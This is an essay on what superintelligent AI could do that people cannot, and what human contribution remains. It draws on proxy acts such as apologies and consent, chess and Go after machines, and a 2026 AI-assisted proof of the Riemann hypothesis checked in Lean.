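# What superintelligent systems could do for people that people cannot do themselves, and what human contribution remains

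## What it means for a machine to do something for a person

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at all intellectual activities, including designing machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "superintelligence" its usual definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The prospect raises the questions of whether such a system could do things for people that they could never do for themselves and, if so, whether anything people contribute would still matter.

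Definitions of superintelligence differ mostly over how far a system must outperform humans. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) requires AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on building such a system, requires it to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Arbital entry *Superintelligent* points out that a superintelligence could at best draw against a careful human at noughts and crosses, because the game has a perfect strategy that a child can learn. Outperforming humanity as a whole is much harder than outperforming every individual, and Bostrom reserves the term "strong superintelligence" for a system far beyond humanity's combined intellect.

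As of December 2026, no system meets even the lower bar. The strongest systems outperform human experts in some fields, including parts of mathematics, and do worse than them in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect this unevenness to last. They argue that no single scale runs from narrow programs through human-level ability to superintelligence, because any such scale depends on an arbitrary choice of which tasks to count and how heavily to weight them. If they are right, a machine can transform one activity long before it counts as superintelligent, and it makes more sense to assess its abilities task by task.

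### Four senses of "cannot"

"People can't do that" covers several quite different situations.

Sometimes people can't do something because of the limits of the human mind or body. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that nobody can detect electrical fields in water unaided, and that human working memory holds very little at once. People have long used tools to get around such limits. A superintelligence would extend this process to thought itself. Bostrom calls this quality superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans can't manage in practice, whatever their speed.

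People could do some tasks themselves if they lived longer or if there were more people. For example, a search through old records might need 200,000 hours of competent reading, which is about a hundred working years for one person, so nobody attempts it. A thousand copies of a program, each reading ten times as fast as a person, would finish in twenty hours. This combines what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, and collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together. This saves time only when the job can be split up, so a study that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years.

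Missing knowledge is another kind of limit. In 1900 no doctor could treat an infection with penicillin because nobody knew what the mould did, though there were plenty of doctors and they were intelligent enough. People eventually found out through more work, and a more capable system might have found out sooner by choosing better experiments or noticing something in existing results. Some knowledge is missing only because the people who have it keep it to themselves. Wei, in *What's left for humans?*, sees no path for AI to win where people guard the critical facts closely, as in matchmaking or expensive property. That looks like a limit on access more than on intelligence, and it disappears once someone shares the facts.

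Some acts count only if a particular person performs them. Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, gives the example of someone who has agreed to mow the lawn, is terrible at it, and pays a gardener. The lawn looks better and nobody complains. The same person is also terrible at comforting people, and when their partner's sister dies, they pay a psychologist to console the partner. The psychologist may be much better at it, but the partner still has good reason to feel let down, because she wanted comfort from the person she is in a relationship with. Battisti calls the mowing an outcome-based obligation and the consoling an authenticity-based one.

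Apologies work in a similar way. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) draw on the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest kind of apology, one of which is that the speaker has the standing to accept the blame. They argue that chatbots cannot apologise at all, because they lack linguistic and moral agency. Even if they are wrong, or some future system acquires that agency, a machine that could apologise for its own misdeeds still could not apologise for yours, except as a bystander who regrets what you did.

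English law treats certain kinds of consent this way. When an adult lacks the mental capacity to make a decision, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* often allows somebody else to make it, but nothing in the Act permits anyone to consent on that person's behalf to marriage, sexual relations or a child's placement for adoption. According to the official note on these *Excluded decisions*, if a birth parent is unable to consent to adoption, separate rules allow for dispensing with the consent. The adoption can then go ahead without the parent's consent, but no attorney or deputy gives it for them.

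People often act through others, usually because they lack the time, expertise or material resources to act themselves (Garcia-Godinez, 2026, *Proxy Responsibility*). These shortages are similar to those described above, and a capable machine could relieve them. But the person must still authorise the action, even when someone else carries it out. An estate agent may be able to sell your house far better than you could, but still needs your permission to sell it. Even an apology can sometimes be made by proxy. In an example from Edlich and Vandieken's *Acting on Behalf of Another*, Laura insults and shoves a neighbour, and her partner Trish apologises for her. The apology is primarily Laura's to make, but if the couple have an understanding that each may speak for the other, Trish's words can be a real apology on Laura's behalf. If Laura has refused, Trish is only pretending to apologise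 for her.

When people lack the physical or mental ability, time or knowledge to get a result, anything that produces the result solves the problem, so greater ability helps. Consent and apologies have no separate result to produce, because who gives them is part of what they are. Greater ability can't replace the person in these cases, just as a steadier hand doesn't help a forger produce a better example of another person's signature.

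The people involved partly decide which acts belong in this class. Battisti allows that one couple may treat the weekly shop as a chore while another treats it as something they owe each other in person. Customs could move in either direction as machines improve, but people would have to change their minds about what counts, and greater machine capability alone would not settle the matter.

### What people contribute

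When a town wants a footbridge, somebody has to provide direction by deciding whether to build one at all, where to put it, and what would make it good. Then comes the work of designing and building it. Somebody also does verification, which means checking that the bridge will hold, and a trusted computer program can do some of this. Somebody may also have an understanding of why the bridge holds, enough to explain the design and adapt it to another river. An inspector can verify the bridge without this understanding, by driving a heavy lorry over it. Somebody has accountability for the bridge and takes the blame if it falls down. There may also be a volunteer who spends weekends laying planks because they enjoy it, and who would be sorry if a machine finished the job overnight.

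A machine can take over one of these parts without taking over the others, but it may not share the accountability. If an owner and an estate agent both know that a house is defective and sell it anyway, Garcia-Godinez holds both to blame. But a proxy has to be an agent who can accept the role. A dog can't, and its owner is responsible for any damage it does. Whether an AI system is more like the estate agent or the dog is unsettled. If it is more like the dog, handing work to it leaves the remaining people with more to answer for, because it can't share the blame.

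Any of these parts can matter in two ways. A contribution is instrumental if the outcome would be worse, slower or absent without it. It is constitutive if the thing would not be the same thing without it, as with keeping one's own promise. A quick test is to imagine a substitute who does the part better. The contribution was instrumental if everyone is simply better off, as with the gardener, and at least partly constitutive if the improvement misses the point, as with the psychologist.

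Instrumental contributions last only as long as nothing else does the job as well or as cheaply, so a sufficiently capable machine could make all of them unnecessary. Bostrom distinguishes a world that no longer needs paid human work from one that needs almost no human effort of any kind. More instrumental contributions have disappeared in the second. Constitutive contributions don't face this competition, but they can be trivial, like sneezing, which nobody else can do for you.

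A further complication is that people often value being needed. Gervet observes in *Does meaning require authorship?* that a scientist wants to make the discovery and a doctor wants to save lives, and that people fear a future that no longer depends on them. A doctor who feels this way loses something when a machine cures the patient, even though the patient is no worse off. The doctor valued making a contribution that patients needed, and a hobby can't replace that. Wei is more hopeful about a different kind of value. A parent's support matters even if a machine gives better life advice, partly because the parent is giving up some of a finite life to provide it.

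### A wedding speech

Sarah Roth, a 30-year-old from Minnesota, had never given a wedding speech when her older sister asked her for one. Her idea was to tell the story from the point of view of her sister's dog, Luna, but she wasn't sure how to make it work. According to InsideHook's *The "Agony" or ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT wrote a full five-minute speech, and Roth used most of it word for word. The speech was a success. A few people gave her odd looks when they found out how she had written it, but her sister admitted she had used ChatGPT to organise her vows.

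If the machine wrote better than any professional and had read every message the sisters ever exchanged, it would not need Roth to help with the drafting, where her trouble was inexperience. Her private knowledge would also become unnecessary, though more slowly. With a present-day chatbot, Roth has to check whether a story is true and whether it would mortify the groom, but a system with all the messages could do much of that checking. A better machine might even have thought of the dog first. Roth's contributions were all means to a good speech, and the speech might be funnier without them.

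The rest of the task is harder to hand to a machine. The bride asked Roth, her sister, to speak, so Roth decides what she wants to tell her and whether a given text says it. Roth also has to give the toast herself, because even a better speech played through a loudspeaker would not be a toast from the bride's sister. She has to mean the words, which requires understanding them. If a joke hurts somebody, the family will blame her, and saying that a chatbot wrote it will be a weak excuse.

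People disagree about whether a machine can do the thinking for someone. David Murray, who runs the Professional Speechwriters Association, recalls that when his family asked him to speak at a wedding, they wanted him to "sit there and think hard" about the people in question. Murray has a professional interest in this view, but Battisti's account of apologies also supports it if one extends it to toasts. On that account, words count as yours only if you have gone through the thinking and feeling that produced them, so a machine that imitated Roth perfectly would still leave that part undone. In a later reply to a critic, *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, Battisti (2025) accepts a chatbot as a proofreader, which might flag a sentence that a partner could misread, but not as a co-author, because the recipient can no longer tell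 who contributed what. The critic, Lavazza, thinks co-writing can help a relationship by giving people words they would not have found alone. Roth's case falls between proofreading and co-writing, since she insists that the ideas were all hers first, but most of the sentences weren't. Less is at stake in a toast than in an apology, though, so Lavazza's view seems more plausible for Roth than for someone who has just hurt their partner.

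All of this would hold if the ghostwriter were human. In *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, Weirich (2023) considers a teenager whose mother writes an apology for them, and finds the same ground for disappointment: whoever wrote the apology is outside the relationship. (Weirich also grants that asking for help can be an act of care when a person feels unable to express what the other deserves.) So the contribution that remains is Roth's own, and a brilliant human stranger would be no better placed to make it than the chatbot.

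Plenty of people seem to share the reaction. In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) ran six studies with 3,935 British participants, who often thought less of people for handing tasks to AI. The effect was strongest for love letters, apologies and wedding vows and much weaker for computer code or schedules. It persisted when the user was honest about using AI and had good reasons. The studies measured opinions of the user, so they don't quite show that a vow written by AI fails as a vow.

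Roth might also have kept quiet. In two experiments described by the University of Michigan, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed AI-written personal messages to more than 1,300 people in the United States. Readers who knew that AI had written a message rated the sender lower. Readers who had no information about the source assumed that a person had written it, and thought well of the sender. Silence would therefore probably not have lowered the guests' opinion of Roth. Something may still have been missing, because their good opinion would have rested partly on a false belief about who had done the thinking.

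The same three questions apply to far larger undertakings than a toast:

1. What could the system do that people could not? The answer should specify the sense of "cannot", since work that people lacked the hours for is a different achievement from work beyond any human mind.
2. Which human parts did the result need? To find out, take a part away and see whether the outcome gets worse.
3. Which parts did people value regardless? What they go on doing after a machine does it better is stronger evidence here than what they tell a survey.

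## Chess and Go after machines became unbeatable

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He had beaten it the year before and won the first game of the rematch. Rough Type's *The master and the machine* describes the second game as the turning point, when Deep Blue rattled him with a series of strong moves. The computer built up a better position and then prevented any counterplay. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019), this surprised Kasparov so much that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the accusation for nearly 20 years.

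Kasparov thought matches between champions and computers were worth watching only from 1994 to 2004, because computers went so quickly from too weak to too strong (quoted in Juul (2010), *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess*). But he estimated that by 1977 machines were already better than all but the top 5% of humans (repeated in Collins, *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*). Most people who play chess have therefore been unable to beat the best machines for decades, and they have kept playing.

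### Teams of people and computers

After losing, Kasparov still hoped that people and machines could play better chess together than either could alone, an idea he describes in *The Chess Master and the Computer*. "Freestyle" tournaments tested this by allowing players any help, including chess programs and other people. In June 2005, with four players left in one of the first big events, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* tentatively concluded that the world's strongest chess player was a grandmaster with a computer.

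Four days later two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. They ran four commercial engines on three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong colleague helping him, by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) records a suspicion that some top grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, had secretly helped them. Kasparov said he hadn't, and pointed out that such help would have been legal.

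Kasparov concluded from the result that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The amateurs contributed little chess judgement. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human in such a team mostly decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed. These decisions improved the team's results, since the same engines did worse without them.

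Teams of humans and computers never had an overwhelming advantage over computers alone. In 2007 a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing on its own, came first in a freestyle qualifier with 112 entrants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It then came sixth in the final, which a married couple won with computer help (Nickel 2007, in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to compare the freestyle games of 2005–2008 with games that computers had played alone. In his *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, human and computer teams account for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move, but their average error per move was slightly higher than the computers'. The teams may have found the best move more often but made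 larger errors when they missed it.

By 2014 the teams' lead was narrow. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a tournament in which 30 entrants could guide their engines or let them play unaided. After 18 of the 29 rounds, guided engines led unguided ones by 53.5 to 42.5, and 59 of those 96 games were draws. The guided engines scored about 65% with the white pieces, which move first, and about 44% with black. Nickel concludes that people helped mainly by exploiting the opening, and that their advantage almost vanished when they gained nothing from it.

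Human involvement also had drawbacks, because people used up time operating the software, made slips and misread what it showed them. One player, Erdogan Günes, had a winning queen check, but he trusted several engines that rated it a draw and traded down into an equal endgame. His opponent, who was watching another engine, saw the win while Günes was still thinking. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, Stockfish took three minutes to find the move, and another engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly above the alternatives. Deciding which engine to use and how long to run it was the human's job in freestyle chess, and a faster engine leaves less of that job to do.

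In the game described in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, a grandmaster played Stockfish with help from the older engine Rybka, but his skill didn't make up for having the weaker program. On move 15 he "blindly followed" Rybka's suggestion and lost a pawn for nothing, which is nearly always fatal against an engine that strong.

Nobody can say exactly when people stopped contributing. Engines made fewer and fewer mistakes for a person to catch, while the person still made mistakes and caused delays. Marginal Revolution adds that engines eventually became so strong that choosing between them no longer made sense. The choice mattered again once engines appeared that worked on quite different principles, but by 2024 a program was making it. Engines are now much stronger than people. In May 2025 an engine beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 to 2 in fast games in which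 it started without one of its knights (The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025)).

### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. The game has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many people expected that automating it would take decades. *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* recalls that the South Korean professional Lee Sedol called Go "incomparably more subtle" than chess a few years before he faced a machine. In March 2016 Lee, who had won 18 world titles, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo.

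AlphaGo's famous 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol went against long tradition, and the program put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000 (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*). Lee said afterwards that the match had made him question human creativity and realise that he had to study Go more. Ke Jie, the world number one, lost 3–0 to a later version in 2017. Gobet and Sala quote him as saying that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go".

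Lee retired in November 2019. He told reporters that he could no longer compete with the machines, and that even if he became number one he would not be at the top. He was right about the distance. No human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), while AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned entirely by playing itself, reached 5,185. On the usual formula, a player that far behind would expect to win about one game in 1,600. (The figure is rough, because ratings that high come only from machines playing each other.)

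### What players learned from the machines

The profession's response was closer to Lee's first reaction, that he had to study more, than to his retirement. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made in the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to choose its best move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. They scored the human's move as 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 52% chance of winning when KataGo's gave 55% scored 97.

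The quality of play had changed comparatively little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in the records, and called it novel. Players began to make novel moves earlier in the game, and those moves were better. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored about 0.6 points below other moves by the same player at the same stage. Afterwards the deficit was about 0.1, even though the other moves had improved by 0.6. An improvement of that size is small for a single move, but it adds up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

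Memorising what their programs showed them can't account for all of the players' improvement. Memorisation was a particular concern because a program of the same kind graded the moves. About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but Shin and colleagues removed those and still found the improvement in the rest. They also found it between moves 21 and 50, by which time 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

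Showing that the machines caused the improvement is harder, because other things also changed after 2016. *Computers and chess masters* describes another study by Shin's group that used military service in South Korea as a comparison. It found that professionals serving in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. A separate study found that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

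The Go professionals studied on their own with whatever the programs showed them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find particular ideas inside a machine and teach them to people. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. When it considers a position, it compares possible lines of play and picks one. The researchers recorded the activity of its neural network as lists of numbers, z⁺ along the line it chose and z⁻ along a worse line. They then looked for the sparsest list of weights v for which

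v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a v represents something that the chosen plan has more of, and the researchers called it a concept. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.)

To test whether the concepts they found this way could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each one and checked whether it improved on new examples. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then compared the rest with AlphaZero's games and with games between human grandmasters, and discarded 27.1% of those remaining because they did not fit AlphaZero's games better than the grandmasters' games.

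Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took the lessons. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's answers, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
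| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, Black drives it away with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to the square where the grandmaster had originally wanted to put it. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and end up with the better position.

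The study had only four players and about a hundred answers, and Schut and colleagues rightly call it a proof of concept. It had no comparison group, the later puzzles may have been easier, and the first round may have taught the players only to expect strange moves. Still, these were some of the best players alive, and they seem to have learned something from a few dozen examples without an explanation in words, which the researchers themselves struggled to give. A person can apparently begin to use a machine's idea before anyone understands it well enough to explain it.

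### The achievement gap

If people are playing better than ever, it isn't obvious what Lee lost. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm began with his retirement when they argued in 2021 that automation creates "achievement gaps", in which people lose opportunities to achieve something because machines now do the part that made it an achievement. They were mainly concerned with paid work.

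On this account, four things determine how much of an achievement something is. The result should have value, or at least do no harm. The person must have caused it, and not by luck, so someone who wins the lottery hasn't achieved their wealth. It should have required something of the person, such as effort or years of training, and they should have done it voluntarily.

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation weakens the first three conditions. Workers who maintain the machines or follow their instructions produce something less valuable than they did before, much as a band's road crew contributes less than the band. The causal link weakens because the machine is there to do what the person used to do. The work also takes less effort, which is usually why the employer bought the machine. Even the people in charge can lose out. AlphaGo's designers built a remarkable program, but they didn't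 find its winning moves and couldn't have. Danaher and Nyholm think automation affects the fourth condition less, partly because so many people already have little choice about their work.

Lee himself fits this account surprisingly badly. If he had stayed and won a 19th world title, it would have been as much of an achievement as the 18th by all four conditions. He would have found the moves himself, after a lifetime of training, and nobody would have forced him to play. Danaher and Nyholm regard his titles as neither good nor bad for the world, though they show excellence that deserves praise, and the same would have been true of the 19th.

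After AlphaGo, Lee could no longer be the best player, human or machine, which he had also cared about. He may also have lost the chance to discover things about Go that no person or program had known before, which is closer to what Ke Jie was mourning. The case for an achievement gap is stronger for discovery, because a player who finds a brilliant move today may learn that evening that a program on a laptop already ranks it first. But many players never expected to be the best or to discover anything, and they lost much less.

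Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, objects to the word "gap". Danaher and Nyholm modelled their idea on the "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and it seems right to blame somebody, but nobody can rightly be blamed. Tigard thinks praise doesn't work this way. If you feel grateful to an old friend for remembering your birthday, and then learn that their calendar sent the message automatically, you stop feeling grateful because you realise there was nothing to be grateful for. In the same way, once people learn that no human found a move, they stop thinking that some human deserves praise for it. This seems right about praise, but it doesn't answer Lee's complaint, which wasn't about missing credit. Tigard accepts that people may lose chances to achieve things at work.

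In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) asks whether automation destroys more achievements than it creates. He grants that some will disappear but thinks Danaher and Nyholm haven't shown an overall loss, and he describes two ways people can gain. In "achievement spread", a machine takes over a subordinate task, which lets many less skilled people succeed at the larger one, as when a program helps a rural doctor cure patients who would otherwise have died. In an "achievement swap", a machine takes over one task and frees people for others that are at least as worthwhile. Scripter quotes an economist as saying that statistical software replaced onerous calculation with the difficult but enjoyable work of building models.

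In freestyle chess, engines spread achievement to Cramton and Stephen, amateurs who could never have beaten a grandmaster at an ordinary board. The engines also swapped the task of calculating moves for that of managing the programs that calculated them. But Scripter expects achievement to spread mostly where one person's success doesn't come at another's expense, as when two doctors both save lives. Only one team can win a tournament, so the amateurs gained at Dobrov's expense. The swap was also temporary, since the engines soon needed no managing. Scripter limits his optimism about medicine to the near and middle term. He concedes that if a device let anybody heal by touch, healing might no longer be an achievement, because it would be easy. A superintelligence would be much closer to that device than to statistical software.

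Scripter also thinks that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe one of their main examples, the warehouse worker who follows a route set by an algorithm. Choosing a path between shelves was never much of an achievement, and moving parcels quickly for a whole shift is still hard, so arguably no achievement has been lost. But the worker has lost control over the work, and the scanner that gives the directions also lets managers track every item. Scripter calls this an "autonomy gap". An employer who saw only an achievement gap might respond with prizes for the fastest picker, which would leave the surveillance in place. Professional Go players study with the machines but choose every move themselves during a game, so they have no autonomy gap of this kind.

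### Why people still play each other

People kept playing Go after Lee retired. *Opening strategies in the game of go* calls the superhuman programs a boon because AlphaGo's victory drew wide attention to the game and players then got excellent teaching tools. Its database has 31,559 games by 1,852 human players from the years after that victory. Chess still has a human world championship nearly thirty years after Deep Blue.

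Engines have made cheating easy, because a phone now plays far better than the world champion. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann. Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was younger but denied ever cheating at the board, and nobody has proved that he did. A player who secretly consults an engine plays better chess than an honest one, yet people feel cheated. Unlike in freestyle chess, where only the moves counted, in ordinary chess it matters who found them. The player's own thinking is therefore a constitutive contribution, which a stronger machine can't supply.

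Part of the appeal may be that the players have something at stake. The 2003 Los Angeles Times essay *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* describes Kasparov shouting "Machine cannot beat me!" two years after his defeat, and the torment that Deep Blue had caused him and could never feel itself. People can also measure themselves against a human opponent. They know roughly what it takes to see ten moves ahead because they have tried and failed, and an engine that sees further doesn't show them what a person can do.

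All this is encouraging, but games are unusual in ways that protect the human role. Their rules are fixed, and the rules of chess and Go can ban outside help. Players can easily find opponents of similar strength, however strong the machines become. Most importantly, nobody needs the result. Players want the difficulty, which the philosopher Bernard Suits made part of his definition of a game. The people who will cross a new footbridge, by contrast, want the safest design available, and they would be right to object if the engineers ignored a better design for the satisfaction of working one out themselves.

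The ban on machine help during games may explain why the Go professionals improved. They had to play without the machine, so they had good reason to learn from it. Someone who can give every question at work to a machine has much less reason to learn how it reached the answer.

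## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unlike chess players, who want the difficulty, mathematicians also want the answer. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes a coffee break at a Harvard workshop on AI in October 2024. Nobody in the group minded whether a person or a machine solved the problem they cared about most, as long as they got to read the proof. When the journalist asked whether that included the Riemann hypothesis, the mood seemed to cool slightly. Two years later a mathematician and an AI system proved the hypothesis, but nobody could read the proof.

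### What Riemann proposed

Prime numbers are whole numbers above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and themselves, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. They become rarer as numbers get larger, and no simple rule gives the next one. But mathematicians can estimate very well how many primes are below a given number x. The standard estimate, the logarithmic integral li(x), gives about 78,628 primes below a million, which is about 130 more than the true number, 78,498.

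The Riemann hypothesis amounts to a guarantee about the size of this error. If π(x) is the true number of primes up to x, then for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards,

|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

Using a constant that mathematicians worked out in the 1970s, the error in the expected number of primes up to a million is at most about 550. As x grows, √x becomes a smaller fraction of x, so the number of primes stays close to the expected number however far you count.

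Bernhard Riemann expressed it differently in 1859. He was studying the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s is a complex number. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it marks a point on a plane instead of a line. (The sum only works if the real part is above 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to the rest of the plane, apart from the point s = 1.) The points where the function equals zero determine how far the primes stray from their expected number. Some of these zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find and harmless. Riemann thought it very probable that all the others lie on one vertical line, where the real part is exactly 1/2. A zero off that line would mean larger swings in the count of primes.

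Riemann wrote that he had tried briefly to prove this, failed, and put the question aside because he didn't need a proof for his immediate purpose. Others tried for the next 167 years. Their attempts ranged from classical analysis to methods borrowed from geometry and physics, and Connes (2026) surveyed them in *The Riemann Hypothesis* nine months before the proof appeared. Meanwhile, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), number theorists proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then".

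Hardly anyone expected a proof soon. In July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected one in the 2040s (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao thought that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

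Mathematicians had already proved a simpler analogue of the hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. André Weil proved it around 1940 using deep methods, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary argument for an important class of cases. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial for which every solution is a zero that counts many times, just as x = 0 counts twice as a zero of x². A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as 50 of them, there can be at most 20 solutions.

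Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, because a repeated zero is also a zero of its derivative. The ordinary primes are whole numbers, and with whole numbers there is nothing obvious to differentiate, so Stepanov's method didn't work for them.

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked its system, Claude, to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found a lesser result about the zeta function. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined that result. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers. One group of results concerned the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", the weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. TechSpot quotes Tao as calling this the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years".

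Alpöge published his own proof on 20 November with a short statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Its timeline runs 41 days, from OpenAI's announcement of a result called the Stepanov determinant on 6 October to the generalised Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. The generalised hypothesis extends Riemann's claim to a family of related functions that govern, for example, how many primes end in a 7.

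Alpöge had secretly planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He and Claude began in a toy setting, a simplified problem for trying out ideas. There they combined two different ideas, one of which gave a very simple route to one of the field's most celebrated results. Alpöge then looked for a situation that resembled the toy one but was closer to the real problem, and found it in the theory of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. He wrote that from that point "Claude began to leave me in awe."

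His example is Claude's suggestion for how many theta lifts to chain together. A theta lift is an operation that turns one automorphic form into another. In the new argument, each lift does the job of one repeated zero in Stepanov's and substitutes for the differentiation that whole numbers don't allow. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested √X lifts, so counting up to a million would take a thousand. Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he recalls tens of similar moments.

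According to later accounts of the proof, this length works because it balances a benefit against a difficulty. Each extra lift tightens the limit on how far the primes can stray, so the benefit grows in proportion to the length of the chain. But the difficulty of controlling the fractions that appear along the way grows with the square of the length. The two balance at about √X lifts, which limits the error in the count to roughly √X, as the hypothesis requires.

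### Who did what

Alpöge provided the direction. He says in his statement that he had the pair combine the two ideas and led them to the right setting, and choosing that line of attack took judgement. The problem itself was an obvious choice, as the most famous in mathematics, and Anthropic had already given it to Claude. The length of the chain was Claude's idea. Alpöge doesn't say who first thought of the two ideas in the toy setting, and since the timeline starts with somebody else's announcement, part of the credit probably belongs to neither Alpöge nor Claude.

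Claude must have written nearly all of the proof. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. If all the writing took place within the 41 days, it averaged more than 400,000 lines a day. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the proof probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written.

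Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of labour and 500,000 lines. At that rate 17 million lines would take 680 years of labour, though this is only a rough guide because that project used different software. A large enough group of people could in principle have written those lines, so Claude made up for a lack of working hours. The suggestion of √X lifts made up for a lack of knowledge. A human number theorist might eventually have thought of it, but nobody can say when.

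The proof also depends on human work from before 2026. Alpöge's code directly uses only one outside source, the library Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems already written in Lean. More than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib.

### What Lean checks and what people check

A formal proof includes every step, whereas an ordinary proof omits most of them because an expert can fill them in. Someone using Lean first writes down the statement, then instructions for proving it. Lean expands the instructions into a complete chain of elementary steps, each of which applies a fixed rule of logic to axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks the chain and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The check is the same whether a professor or a machine wrote the step, so nobody has to trust Claude. Even clumsy or pointless code can't get a false theorem past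 a kernel that works properly.

People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained this eight days before Alpöge's release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One of his examples is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes it in one line of Lean using "natural numbers", and Lean accepts the line. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the line is false and isn't Fermat's theorem.

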